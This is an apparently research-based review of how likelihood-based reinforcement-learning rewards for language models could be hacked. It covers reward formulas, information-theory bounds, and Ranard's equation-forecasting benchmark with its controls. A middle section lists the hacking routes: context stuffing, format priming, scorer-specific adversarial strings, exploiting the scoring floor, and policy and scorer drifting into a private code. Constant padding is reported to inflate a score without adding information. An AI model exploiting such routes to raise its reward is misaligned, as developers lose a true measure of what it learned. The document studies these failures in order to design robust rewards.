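# Testing whether likelihood-based rewards can be hacked: what each control rules out and what it leaves untested

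## What a likelihood-based reward pays for, and how it could be hacked

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol). Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. Developers mostly use the probabilities to generate text, but they can also use them to measure how predictable an existing passage is from the text before it. A likelihood-based reward uses this measurement for training. One model writes some text, a scoring model takes that text as input, and the reward depends on how much that input raises the probability of a known target text.

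The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a model (the policy) tries out outputs and training adjusts its weights to make the highest-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking usually means that a policy finds outputs that score well without doing what the designers wanted. With a likelihood-based reward, the worry is that some text will make the target more probable without being informative about it.

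### Why such rewards attract interest

The standard method for training models to reason gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so it needs a way to check answers. For mathematics and code, a program can usually do this, though it must count 8/5, 1.6 and a typeset fraction as the same answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* that such rule-based checks do not extend to chemistry, law or medicine, and that the common substitute, a second language model acting as judge, uses memory during training and is itself open to reward hacking.

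A likelihood-based reward needs only a reference text. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, note that one pass over the reference answer gives the reward, without sampling an answer, and that models already optimise the same quantity in pretraining. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, apply the idea to ordinary documents, using each document's next token as the reference, so almost any written text can serve as training material. But the reward then depends entirely on the scoring model's probabilities, with no independent check of correctness.

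### One equation, scored

In *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, Ranard (2026) audits a reward of this type without training any model on it, and includes a toy case small enough to follow token by token. In the toy case, the target (the text to predict) is X + A + B, the right-hand side of an equation. In the full task, a model called the predictor (the policy, if it were being trained) writes a guess, called the message, without seeing the target. The toy case instead uses fixed strings as messages, chosen for comparison.

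A second model, the scorer, receives the message inside a fixed template called the scaffold. The scorer is Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters. The scaffold contains, in order, a comment announcing a first equation, the equation completed with the message, a comment announcing the same equation again, and the equation's opening. After this repeated opening, the scorer assigns a probability to each token of the true target in turn. It does not grade the message itself.

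After "X + A +", the scorer gave the final token, B, a probability of 0.644 when the message slot was empty and 0.998 when it contained the exact right-hand side. Researchers use the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.44 and −0.002, because logarithms add where probabilities multiply. The unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits), and zero means perfect prediction, while more negative values are worse. Averaged over the target's tokens, the log-probability was −3.305 with an empty slot, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 4 percent, and −0.008 with the exact right-hand side.

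Ranard also tried a condition with no forecast. The scorer's only context before the equation's opening was the sentence "Here are some equations involving some sums." The average log-probability rose to −1.949, a typical token probability of about 14 percent. Part of that gain may come from dropping the scaffold, which this condition did not use. Still, the sentence indicates at most that a plus sign is coming, not which symbols the equation adds.

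### Lift and the clipped score

From here on X, Y and Z stand for roles, not for symbols in the toy equation. X is the scorer's context, meaning the source text it sees besides the message; Z is the message; Y is the target, with tokens y₁ to y_T. The predictor often sees more than X. In Ranard's main task it gets the preceding 10,000 characters of a paper, while the scorer's prompt holds only the beginning of the equation and the message. Lift is the gain that the message brings per target token:

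lift(X, Z, Y) = (1/T) log p(Y ∣ X, Z) − (1/T) log p(Y ∣ X)

For the exact forecast in the toy case, this gives −0.008 + 3.305, or about 3.30 nats per token. The second term is the baseline. Other baselines could be used, such as the scorer's performance when it receives extra source text instead of a message, so a lift figure is hard to interpret without knowing which baseline it uses.

A plain average has a weakness. When a message matches the target for several tokens, the scorer's predictions sharpen around the expectation that the match will continue, and a harmless difference in notation at the next token then costs far more than it would have otherwise. A few such tokens can swamp a useful forecast. Ranard therefore puts a floor under each token:

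clipped score = (1/T) Σₜ max( log p(yₜ ∣ X, Z, y₍<t₎), −2 )

A floor of −2 is a probability of about 0.135, and every token less likely than that scores −2. With this floor, the empty slot scores −1.543, the generic sentence −1.103 and the exact forecast −0.008. The clipped lift over the empty slot is therefore 0.44 for the generic sentence and 1.53 for the exact forecast.

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, make the same comparison using perplexity. Their policy writes a plan for the next chapter of a real book, and the reward depends on the percentage by which the plan lowers the scorer's perplexity on the true chapter. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, so the percentage equals 100 × (1 − e^(−lift)). The reward starts at an improvement of 0.05 percent and reaches its maximum at 2 percent, which is a lift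 of only 0.02 nats per token. A slight benefit from having any plan at all could therefore be enough for the full reward.

### The common forms of the reward

In most published training methods, the message is the model's chain of thought, the target is a reference answer from the dataset, and the policy acts as its own scorer. The methods differ in how they turn token probabilities into one number. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 in one case and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 in another. The table treats the first case as the scorer without a message and the second as the scorer with one.

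| Reward | Formula | Without → with message | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | log p(Y ∣ X, Z) | −5.07 → −3.46 | Kwiatkowski and colleagues |
| Log-probability per token | (1/T) log p(Y ∣ X, Z) | −1.69 → −1.15 | Kwiatkowski and colleagues |
| Probability | p(Y ∣ X, Z) | 0.006 → 0.032 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Average token probability | (1/T) Σₜ p(yₜ ∣ X, Z, y₍<t₎) | 0.54 → 0.55 | Yu and colleagues |
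| Log-ratio against a no-message baseline | log p(Y ∣ X, Z) − log p₀(Y ∣ X) | 0 → 1.61 | Hatamizadeh and colleagues |
| Clipped score | (1/T) Σₜ max(log p(yₜ ∣ X, Z, y₍<t₎), −2) | −0.82 → −0.82 | Ranard |

Raising one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the probability of the whole answer by five, barely changes the average token probability, and leaves the clipped score unchanged because both values are below the floor. Yu and colleagues chose the average because they wanted a reward that a synonym in the reference answer could not distort.

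The plain probability has a different justification: if exactly one answer string is correct, p(Y ∣ X, Z) is the chance that the policy writes that string after its reasoning, so the reward equals the average of the usual 0-or-1 reward over the answers the policy might have sampled. For long answers, the probability becomes too small to be useful, but its logarithm remains usable. For example, a 100-token answer with a probability of 0.9 at every token has a total probability of about 0.00003.

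Subtracting a no-message baseline usually doesn't change which messages are reinforced. These methods typically sample several messages for the same prompt and reinforce each one according to how far its reward is above that of the others. The baseline is the same for all of them, so it cancels. Hatamizadeh and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the network as their baseline and argue that the lag mitigates reward hacking, because the evolving model would drift too far from a frozen copy, while an unlagged copy would push the ratio toward zero and invite degenerate strategies. But in the equations they give, subtracting the group average cancels the baseline term, so the lag changes the reported size of the reward but not the ranking of messages. A baseline can affect training when a cutoff is applied after the subtraction. Yu and colleagues subtract the score of the answer without reasoning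 and then clip the difference to the range from 0 to 1. The perplexity thresholds for story plans work similarly.

It matters more who does the scoring. When the policy scores its own messages, Kwiatkowski and colleagues write the gradient of the log-probability reward as the average of two terms:

log p(Y ∣ X, Z) · ∇ log π(Z ∣ X) + ∇ log p(Y ∣ X, Z)

π is the policy's distribution over messages. The left-hand term favours messages after which the target was probable. The right-hand term is ordinary supervised training, which makes the target more probable after whatever message precedes it. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the chain of thought arrives at 7 apples but the correct answer is 6. The supervised term still trains the model to write 6. To dampen this effect, they weight the term by the answer's probability. In any such setup, the reward can rise without the messages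 getting better. If the scorer is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed, only a change in the messages can raise the reward.

### Three designs that are easy to confuse

Papers describe all three of the following as rewards based on a model's own probabilities, and the formulas can look nearly identical.

A self-confidence reward has no target text. It measures how probable or how sharply peaked the policy's own predictions were while it answered a question. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform, averaged over the response. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares four such formulas. One of them, confusingly named trajectory-level entropy, is the per-token log-probability from the table with the policy's own answer in place of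 Y. Since no outside text enters the calculation, a hack is anything that raises confidence without raising correctness. The policy might write repetitive text, or it might append a second problem that is already solved, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues observed with a fixed scorer. These failures are weak evidence about rewards with a target, because predictable text doesn't raise those rewards unless it helps predict words the policy didn't write.

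A hidden-target reward increases with the probability of a text the policy has not seen, given the policy's message. Ranard and every training method in the table use this setting. A hack here is a message that raises the target's probability without carrying information about that particular target. This information need not be insight. Correctly guessing an author's notational habits, for example, is a real forecast, and Ranard acknowledges that his score mixes such surface modelling with reasoning and cannot separate them.

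*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) rewards a plan for how much it improves the prediction of its own chapter, minus a weighted measure of how much it improves the prediction of a random chapter from a different book. The subtraction lowers the reward for advice that would suit any chapter. A plan that merely repeats names and phrases from earlier in the same book would probably still be rewarded, since those would not help predict the other book's chapter.

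A seen-target reward goes to a writer who already has the target. Ranard includes the limiting case, in which the message is the target itself, as a reference point for how high the score can go, not as a proposed reward. If someone trained on a seen-target reward, for instance to obtain summaries or explanations, copying the target would be the obvious hack. The message would be fully informative, but the lift would not measure the writer's ability to predict.

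Designs meant to hide the target can reveal it by accident. Ranard removed 17 cases in which the target appeared word for word in the text given to the predictor. Gurung and Lapata used only books published in or after 2024, to limit the chance that their models had seen them in pretraining. Their policy does receive a synopsis of the coming chapter, on average 7.4 percent as long as the chapter, so the target is partly visible by design. The baseline also includes the synopsis, so the reward measures only what the plan adds.

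### The attack routes

For hidden-target rewards, six routes to an undeserved score recur.

- Context stuffing: the policy fills the message with source text, copied or rearranged, that the scorer would not otherwise have seen. The scorer predicts better because it has more of the document.
- Scaffold or format priming: the message contains wording or layout that steers the scorer toward the right kind of text, such as typeset equations, and would do so equally well for any target in the dataset.
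- Scorer-specific adversarial strings: the message exploits peculiarities of one scorer's weights. Such a string could look like gibberish and might have no effect on another model.
- A real forecast with priming added: the policy makes an honest prediction and attaches material that raises the score further. The message is informative, but part of the reward is for something else.
- Exploitation of the scoring rule or baseline: the policy takes advantage of how the reward adds up token probabilities, for instance by sacrificing tokens that already lie below a floor, or it profits from a baseline that is needlessly weak.
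- Joint drift of policy and scorer: where both change during training, they can settle on a private code that no other model could use, or the scorer can learn to predict targets whatever the message contains. A frozen scorer rules this out, but it also gives the policy a fixed object whose weaknesses it can learn.

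## What information theory guarantees about the reward, and where the guarantee stops

If a message carries no information about the target, information theory guarantees that its reward is, on average, at most the scorer's own prediction error. This limit covers both priming and adversarial strings, but it is loose when the scorer predicts badly. It also relies on a definition of information that can count copied source text as highly informative and a correct derivation as uninformative.

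### Splitting the lift into information and correction

The entropy H(Y ∣ X) is the lowest average loss, in nats, that any predictor of Y given X can achieve, and a predictor achieves it by using the true probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the amount by which a predictor's average loss exceeds this minimum. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the predictor's probabilities are exactly right.

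Without a message, the scorer's average loss on the whole target is therefore

E[−log p(Y ∣ X)] = H(Y ∣ X) + D₀

where D₀ is the scorer's average divergence from the true distribution given X. With a message, the same reasoning gives

E[−log p(Y ∣ X, Z)] = H(Y ∣ X, Z) + D_Z

where D_Z is the divergence that remains once the scorer has the message. Lift is the first loss minus the second. The difference between the two entropies is, by definition, the conditional mutual information I(Y; Z ∣ X): how much the message reduces an ideal predictor's uncertainty about the target. So

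expected lift = I(Y; Z ∣ X) + D₀ − D_Z

This derivation is not in any of the cited papers, but it uses only the definitions. Ranard remarks that maximising lift roughly means maximising I(Y; Z ∣ X), and the match is only rough because of the other two terms.

Since D_Z cannot be negative, a message with no information about Y beyond X gains at most D₀ on average. This holds even for gibberish that exploits a quirk in the scorer's weights, because such a string can at best make the scorer's probabilities correct. An informative message can gain up to I(Y; Z ∣ X) + D₀, so a policy that adds priming to a real forecast can be rewarded for both.

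The decomposition also supports an informal argument by Ranard, who expects that a shortcut with no example-specific information will not score close to a message containing the target itself across many varied targets. For the unclipped score, a message containing the true target gains H(Y ∣ X) + D₀, minus a small remainder because the scorer does not copy perfectly. An uninformative message must fall short of that gain by at least H(Y ∣ X) minus the remainder.

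### A biased coin

Suppose the target is one coin flip that lands heads with probability 0.8, and the scorer assigns 0.5 to each side. The scorer's average loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. An ideal predictor, which assigns 0.8 to heads and 0.2 to tails, has an average loss of 0.500 nats. D₀ is the difference, 0.193 nats.

| Message | I(Y; Z ∣ X) | D₀ − D_Z | Expected lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic wording that moves the scorer to 0.8 for heads | 0 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
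| Generic wording that moves the scorer to 0.95 for heads | 0 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| A hint that is right nine times in ten, after which the scorer assigns 0.999 to the side it names | 0.248 | −0.247 | 0.001 |
| The outcome itself, after which the scorer assigns it probability 1 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.693 |

Generic wording earns the full 0.193 only if it moves the scorer to exactly the right probability. Revealing the outcome earns 0.693, and more than a quarter of that comes from correcting the scorer's wrong probability for the coin.

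The hint is a real forecast, but it receives almost no reward because it is wrong one time in ten, and the scorer then loses 6.9 nats. Generic priming receives far more reward despite carrying no information. A floor on the log-probability would cap the loss and raise the hint's reward, but the decomposition does not hold for a clipped score.

### Conditions on the limit

D₀ depends on the true distribution, so nobody can measure it directly, but any better predictor gives a lower bound. If another model predicts the targets from X alone with a loss 0.3 nats lower than the scorer's, D₀ is at least 0.3 nats. The scorer's entire loss without a message is an upper bound, usually a very loose one.

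The limit is also on the average over fresh targets, so a single message can exceed it by luck. In the coin example, wording that moves the scorer to 0.95 gains 0.64 nats whenever the coin lands heads. A policy that trains repeatedly on the same examples could learn which wording happened to raise the reward for each prompt. Its messages would then carry information about the training targets, and the limit of D₀ would no longer apply on the training set. Testing the policy on fresh examples would reveal this memorization.

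The guarantee can also fail when scores are averaged per token and target lengths vary, because short targets get extra weight. If all targets have the same length T, dividing everything by T gives a valid per-token version of the decomposition. But suppose the target is equally likely to be one token or four tokens long, and the scorer correctly assigns 0.5 to each of the two possible texts. A message that raises the scorer's probability for the short text to 0.8 increases the expected per-token score by 0.12 nats, even though D₀ was zero and the message contained no information about the target.

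### The identity for reinforcement pretraining

Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove a closely related identity for their next-token reward. For a fixed preceding text and chain of thought, the expected reward over possible next tokens is the cross-entropy without the thought minus the cross-entropy with it. Cross-entropy is the average loss used above, so each term also splits into entropy plus divergence.

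In their setting, the model samples its thought from the preceding text alone, and their appendix states that the thought and the next token are independent given this text. The information term I(Y; Z ∣ X) is therefore zero, and the whole expected reward is D₀ − D_Z. They call the reward an information gain, but the thought corrects the model's predictions without adding information, in Shannon's sense, about the next token.

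That means the identity cannot distinguish reasoning from priming, but it isn't a flaw in the method, since reasoning from text one already has works the same way. The baseline is a lagging copy of the network, so D₀ is the older copy's error and D_Z is the current copy's. Any difference in skill between the two copies therefore also enters the reward.

They also prove that the average reward over sampled thoughts cannot exceed the improvement from a predictor that averages its probabilities over all those thoughts. This bound, too, is about predictive improvement, whatever causes it.

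### Why Shannon information does not separate honest from dishonest messages

In Ranard's task the information term can be positive, because the predictor receives source text that the scorer lacks. Call this extra text W. The predictor computes its message from X and W, perhaps with some random sampling, and has no access to the target. The data processing inequality says that computation on data cannot increase the data's mutual information with anything else. Applied here, it gives

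I(Y; Z ∣ X) ≤ I(Y; W ∣ X)

If the message is long enough, a verbatim copy of W reaches this maximum, so no forecast or other message can beat context stuffing by Shannon's measure. A length limit weakens this conclusion because a short forecast may preserve more of the relevant information than a short excerpt, though the excerpt can still be informative.

A derivation, by contrast, can earn reward without adding information. Suppose X contains "317 × 46 =" and the target is 14582. X determines the answer completely, so H(Y ∣ X) is zero and no message can add information about Y. But a scorer that is bad at multiplication might give the right answer a probability of only 0.01. If a message containing the worked multiplication raises that probability to 0.99, the lift is 4.6 nats, all of it from D₀ − D_Z, the same term that rewards generic priming.

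### Information that a limited predictor can use

The trouble is that Shannon's definition assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace it with the best predictor from a restricted family V, for instance all models of a given architecture. Their definition has two parts:

H_V(Y ∣ X) = the lowest average loss that any model in V achieves when predicting Y from X

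I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y ∣ ∅) − H_V(Y ∣ X)

Here ∅ means the model receives no input. If V contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to Shannon's. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. In their encryption example, a text encrypted with a known public key has the same Shannon information about any label as the plain text, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other. A realistic language model can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the text. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that a feature computed from some input can have more usable information than the input. The computation adds no information, but it makes the existing information easier to use.

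When a scorer already has some context X, the relevant quantity is what the message Z adds to it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines a conditional version of this kind. Applied to a message, it is H_V(Y ∣ X) − H_V(Y ∣ X, Z), and one can also condition on the predictor's extra source text W.

| Message | Shannon information beyond X | Usable information beyond X | Usable information beyond X and W |
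|---|---|---|---|
| Generic priming | Zero | Zero, if V includes a model that needs no priming | Zero, on the same condition |
| Copy of W | Usually positive | Usually positive | About zero |
| Derivation from X | Zero | Positive, if V cannot do the derivation | Positive, on the same condition |
| Forecast from W | Usually positive | Usually positive | Positive, if V cannot make the forecast itself |

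The measure in the last column comes closest to what designers of a reasoning reward want. It gives no credit for priming or copying and full credit for work that the scorer's family, V, could not have done. In the coin example, a family that includes a model assigning 0.8 to heads has a baseline loss of 0.500, so the priming message gains nothing. Even this measure doesn't isolate reasoning, because guessing an author's notational habits would still earn credit if V could not do it.

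A frozen scorer computes none of these quantities, because it is a single model and usable information involves a search over a family of models. Xu and colleagues also require optional ignorance: for any prediction a model in V makes, V must also contain a model that makes that prediction whatever the input. They use this condition to prove that usable information is never negative and is zero when input and target are independent. A frozen scorer generally cannot ignore a message in this way. In the coin example, wording that moves the scorer's probability of heads to 0.99 gives an expected lift of −0.24, and wording that moves it to 0.8 gives a positive lift despite being independent of the outcome. Even in the original framework, the value for one example can be negative, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, but with a frozen scorer the average can be negative too.

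Estimating usable information properly would mean fitting models from the family with and without the messages. Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates converge if log-probabilities are bounded and the family is not too complex. But the guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. With 1,000 independent examples, log-probabilities between −2 and 2, and 90 percent confidence, one of the two error terms in their bound is 0.31 nats, before accounting for the family's complexity.

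### Data processing as a defence against gaming

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) use the data processing inequality to argue that some evaluations resist gaming. In their setting, several AI agents report on the same source, such as an article to summarise. An overseer without a reference answer rewards each agent according to how much information its report shares with the other agents' reports.

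Suppose one agent has a signal A, another agent's report is B, and the first agent submits θ(A), some altered version of its signal. If θ uses only A and independent randomness, then

I(θ(A); B) ≤ I(A; B)

Distorting a signal cannot increase the true shared information, so reporting the signal unaltered is always at least as good as distorting it. This holds for f-mutual information, a broad class of measures that includes Shannon's mutual information. Each measures how far the joint distribution of two reports is from what it would be if the reports were independent.

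Robertson and Koyejo limit the claim to agents that only process their own signal, with no shared source of randomness. They also say the argument can fail if agents adaptively add unhelpful overlap. For example, two reviewers who both list every proper name in a paper would share a lot of information without writing better reviews.

A likelihood-based reward fails to meet the theorem's conditions in two ways. First, the inequality applies to a score that depends only on true statistical dependence, but lift also contains D₀ − D_Z, which processing can increase. Second, the predictor's signal is the source text, so the counterpart of an unaltered, truthful report is a verbatim copy of that text, and if the theorem did apply, the reward would favor context stuffing.

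A hidden-target reward meets the no-coordination condition better than peer evaluation does, because the target is a fixed text by an outside author and cannot adapt to the policy's messages. Leaked or memorised targets would break this condition. A scorer trained together with the policy would also break it, since the two could coordinate even though the target stays fixed.

### How much information a finite sample can certify

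Even the true mutual information is hard to establish from data. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound valid with 99 percent confidence for every possible distribution. The bound will almost always be below 2 ln N + 5 nats, however large the true mutual information is. For 1,000 samples, that limit is 18.8 nats.

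Robertson and Koyejo extend the result to other f-mutual information measures. Their proof constructs a lookalike of the true distribution that keeps the kN² most probable outcomes, spreads the remaining probability evenly over the next kN², and drops everything else. The number k sets how often the argument may fail. A sample of size N will rarely contain any of the less probable outcomes twice, so the two distributions usually produce samples with the same pattern of repetitions. But the lookalike has at most M = 2kN² outcomes, which limits its information. A method that must be right about both distributions can't certify more information for the original than the lookalike contains.

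For Shannon information, the ceiling is ln M. With N = 1,000 and k = 20, that is 17.5 nats, and a thousand times more data adds only 13.8 nats. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, so it lies between 0 and 1. Its ceiling is 1 − 1/M, and the gap between that ceiling and 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/N². Robertson and Koyejo conclude that bounded measures such as total variation are better suited to adversarial settings.

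A high ceiling does not show that any method reaches it. The theorem covers estimators that use only how often each pair of reports recurs, not the wording. Long texts almost never recur exactly. If every report in a sample is unique, the pattern of repetitions is the same for related and unrelated reports, so such an estimator can't certify anything under either measure. In practice, Robertson and Koyejo use a language model that processes the text of the reports, so their empirical results depend on how well that model performs.

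The logarithmic ceiling can easily be too low for likelihood rewards. A lift of 0.5 nats per token on a 100-token target is 50 nats in total, and certifying that much Shannon information without assumptions about the distribution would take at least 11 billion examples, again with k = 20. For large values, McAllester and Stratos suggest subtracting one cross-entropy from another, each measured with a trained model. This estimator can return large numbers from modest samples, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true information. Lift has the same form, and its error as an estimate of I(Y; Z ∣ X) is exactly D₀ − D_Z.

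### Attacks on information-based scores

Robertson and Koyejo compared an estimator of this form, which used log-probabilities from Llama 3.3-70B, with a score based on total variation. To compute that score, they had GPT-4o-mini judge whether two reports came from the same source, then added its true-positive and true-negative rates and subtracted one. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the reports, following about 30 instructions that ranged from faithful work to deliberate distortion.

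They then altered the surface of Reddit post summaries in four ways. The table also gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a pair of faithful reports scores higher than a pair with one problematic report. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two methods' score changes are on different scales, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Alteration | Likelihood score: change | Likelihood score: AUC | Same-source score: change | Same-source score: AUC |
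|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0.689 | n/a | 0.772 |
| Flipping letter case at regular intervals | −0.032 | 0.618 | +0.070 | 0.707 |
| Reformatting with inserted hash tags | +0.455 | 0.582 | +0.077 | 0.745 |
| Constant padding with the letter X | +0.201 | 0.614 | +0.029 | 0.759 |
| Short hash patterns at regular intervals | +0.214 | 0.552 | +0.113 | 0.714 |

Three of the four alterations raised the likelihood score while making it less accurate at identifying faithful reports. Constant padding is the clearest case, since identical padding on every report carries no information and should leave a true information measure unchanged. The score probably rises because padding in one report makes the same padding in the other easier to predict, and this is counted as shared information. The same-source score was more robust, although every alteration raised it too.

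These results show that a difference of log-probabilities can rise without added information, but the tricks may not transfer to a hidden-target reward, because they rely on putting the same pattern into both texts and a policy can't edit the target. The alterations were also fixed in advance, so the experiment is weak evidence of what an optimiser would find.

High shared information didn't guarantee an accurate report. On CNN/Daily Mail articles, the same-source score averaged 0.636 for human-written summaries and 0.623 for summaries with invented hints of a conspiracy. The conspiracy summaries kept enough of the article to be recognisable. Subtly changing the facts lowered the score to 0.371.

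Robertson and Koyejo did not test agents that optimise for overlap, for example by packing a report with source-specific detail. They note that a bounded score limits how far such an agent could inflate its result, but does not stop its reports from outranking more useful ones. The corresponding attack on a likelihood-based reward is context stuffing.

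## Controls that replace the message with context or an empty template

The limit on an uninformative message's reward depends on the scorer's prediction error, which nobody can measure directly. An experimenter can instead replace the message with something that is plainly not a forecast, score the same targets, and see how much of the gain remains. Ranard did this with source text from the paper, an empty slot, and the target itself. Each substitute tests only one particular form of one shortcut.

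### The equation benchmark

Ranard's test material is 1,363 equation endings from 138 recent physics and mathematics preprints. A script selected displayed equations preceded by at least 10,000 characters of paper text, taking at most ten from each paper. It cut each equation at a relation or operator, such as an equals or plus sign, in its middle third. Everything after the cut is the target, which had to be 50 to 400 characters long. Ranard chose the papers by length, source availability and keyword filters that partly matched his own interests, but he fixed these criteria before scoring anything and did not drop papers after seeing what the models wrote.

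The predictor receives the 10,000 characters before the equation and the equation's opening, and is instructed to write only the continuation, in about the target's length or less. The scorer receives only the opening and the message, placed in the "first equation, same equation" scaffold from the toy case.

Ranard used two frozen scorers from unrelated companies, Qwen3-8B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. His main figures are all clipped scores, in nats per target token.

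### Forecasts against an equal amount of source text

Ranard's main control, same-budget context, imitates context stuffing. It replaces the message with the source text immediately before the equation, up to the length of the target plus 40 characters. The scorer reads this text and then the equation's opening.

The table gives the average gain of a forecast over this control for five of the nine predictor settings. Each average has a standard error of 0.006, which accounts for similarities between equations from the same paper.

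| Predictor | Scorer: Qwen3-8B | Scorer: Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.201 | 0.170 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium reasoning | 0.184 | 0.153 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, high reasoning | 0.108 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, low reasoning | 0.080 | 0.049 |

All nine settings beat the control under both scorers, and the smallest gain is eight standard errors above zero. If we ignore the floor, a gain of 0.201 makes a typical target token about 22 percent more probable.

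The differences between predictors are in one respect better evidence than the gains themselves, because every predictor had the same instruction and wrote into the same slot. Any benefit from merely having typeset mathematics there should therefore be similar for all of them. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning scored 0.121 above GPT-5.4 nano with low reasoning under either scorer, though tidier formatting could explain some of that difference. Reasoning explains little of GPT-5.5's gain, because the model kept 83 percent of it with reasoning switched off and with Qwen3-8B as the scorer. The high setting used almost 4,800 hidden reasoning tokens per equation.

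### The ladder of substitutes

Ranard compared GPT-5.5's high-reasoning forecasts with several substitutes on a subset of 731 equations from 74 papers, this time using only Qwen3-8B as the scorer. The baseline was the scaffold with an empty message slot.

| What the scorer reads | Gain over the empty scaffold | Share of the true target's gain | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold with an empty slot | 0 | 0% | A policy that writes nothing |
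| Same-budget source text, no scaffold | 0.096 ± 0.006 | 17% | Copying nearby text |
| Triple-budget source text, no scaffold | 0.164 ± 0.007 | 29% | Copying more text than the message could hold |
| Scaffold with GPT-5.5's forecast | 0.298 ± 0.010 | 52% | n/a |
| Scaffold with the true target | 0.569 ± 0.013 | 100% | A perfect forecast, or a leaked target |

The empty slot is an easy baseline to beat. The scaffold encourages the scorer to copy the first equation, which ends at the cut when the slot is empty. The scorer then has some reason to expect the second copy to end there too, so almost any plausible continuation might help by removing that false cue. Ranard does not measure this effect, but its possibility is a reason not to treat a gain over the empty slot as evidence of a forecast.

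Beating same-budget context is more informative because it shows that, on average, the forecast helps this scorer more than an equal amount of the text just before the equation. The average advantage was 0.202, but individual equations vary. In one example from Ranard's appendix, the paper has just expanded the left-hand side of an identity, and the target completes the right-hand side. Nearby source text scored 0.321 above the empty scaffold, while a GPT-5.5 forecast with medium reasoning scored 0.288 above it. The source text probably did well because the target reuses several of its terms. A GPT-5.4 nano forecast with the wrong sign and the wrong variables in one term still scored 0.173 above the scaffold.

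Tripling the source text reduced the forecast's average advantage to 0.134. The forecast still scored higher, even though the control used more text than a policy could copy within the length limit. The margin would have been smaller for GPT-5.4 nano, because the extra text added 0.068 to the control's score and nano's low-reasoning forecasts beat same-budget context by only 0.080 on the full benchmark. A training run would also have to enforce the length limit, because Ranard only asks the predictor to keep its continuation short.

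A copying policy could do better than either context control. Both controls use the text immediately before the equation, and even the triple budget covers at most 1,320 of the 10,000 characters that the predictor saw. A policy could search all 10,000 for the most useful passage, such as an earlier equation with the same symbols. Such copying can also be forecasting, if the predictor copies an earlier equation because it expects the author to repeat it. Papers reuse expressions, which is why Ranard kept targets that partly repeat earlier text.

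For 16.3 percent of the equations in the full benchmark, GPT-5.5's forecast already brought the clipped score to −0.10 or better, where the maximum is 0. Ranard takes this as a further obstacle to hacking, because a shortcut would have to compete with many forecasts that are already near the maximum. But a shortcut could distort training without reaching the maximum, as long as it earned more than the policy's honest forecasts. There is room for that, since the true target scored 0.271 higher on average than GPT-5.5's forecasts.

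### Vague and wrong messages in the toy equations

The toy equations can show where a partial gain comes from. Ranard scored two targets, X + A + B and X + B + A, under the same conditions with Qwen3-8B.

| What the scorer reads | Gain for X + A + B | Gain for X + B + A |
|---|---|---|
| A vague sentence about sums, no scaffold | 0.440 | 0.393 |
| A forecast with a wrong symbol, X + Y | 0.642 | 0.721 |
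| A forecast with A and B in the wrong order | 1.135 | 1.484 |
| The exact forecast | 1.534 | 1.911 |

The vague sentence is the clearest case of priming. For X + A + B, its reward is 29 percent of the reward for the exact forecast.

The wrong-symbol forecast scores higher, and Ranard's totals suggest that the whole gain comes from the part of the target it predicted correctly rather than from priming. If each symbol is one token, the target X + A + B has five tokens, and its clipped score of −0.900 per token with this forecast totals −4.50. The scorer gave the final B a probability of 0.607, which accounts for 0.50 nats of the loss, and two tokens at the floor would account for the other 4. That leaves almost no loss for the opening "X +", which the forecast had right. The other target fits the same pattern, with a total of −6.00, equal to three tokens at the floor. The forecast did not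 raise the probability of the final B, which was slightly higher with an empty slot, at 0.644.

The forecast in the wrong order kept about three quarters of the exact forecast's gain, so in this small example having the right symbols mattered more than their order. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, found something similar in ordinary reasoning text. They had one model write out its reasoning on multiple-choice questions, altered the text, and gave it to a model that chose the answer. In one configuration, with 1,500 questions, accuracy was 49.9 percent without the reasoning and 84.2 percent with it. Accuracy was still 83.5 percent with the sentences shuffled and 69.6 percent with all the words in random order.

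Wang and Wei also replaced the reasoning with Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic, which produced almost no gain. Topical text alone was therefore not enough, at least for choosing among listed answers. Their word shuffle would be a useful addition to Ranard's ladder. Scrambling the symbols in each forecast would keep the vocabulary but destroy the structure, so the remaining gain would show how much of the original gain comes from listing the right symbols.

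### Content and format change together

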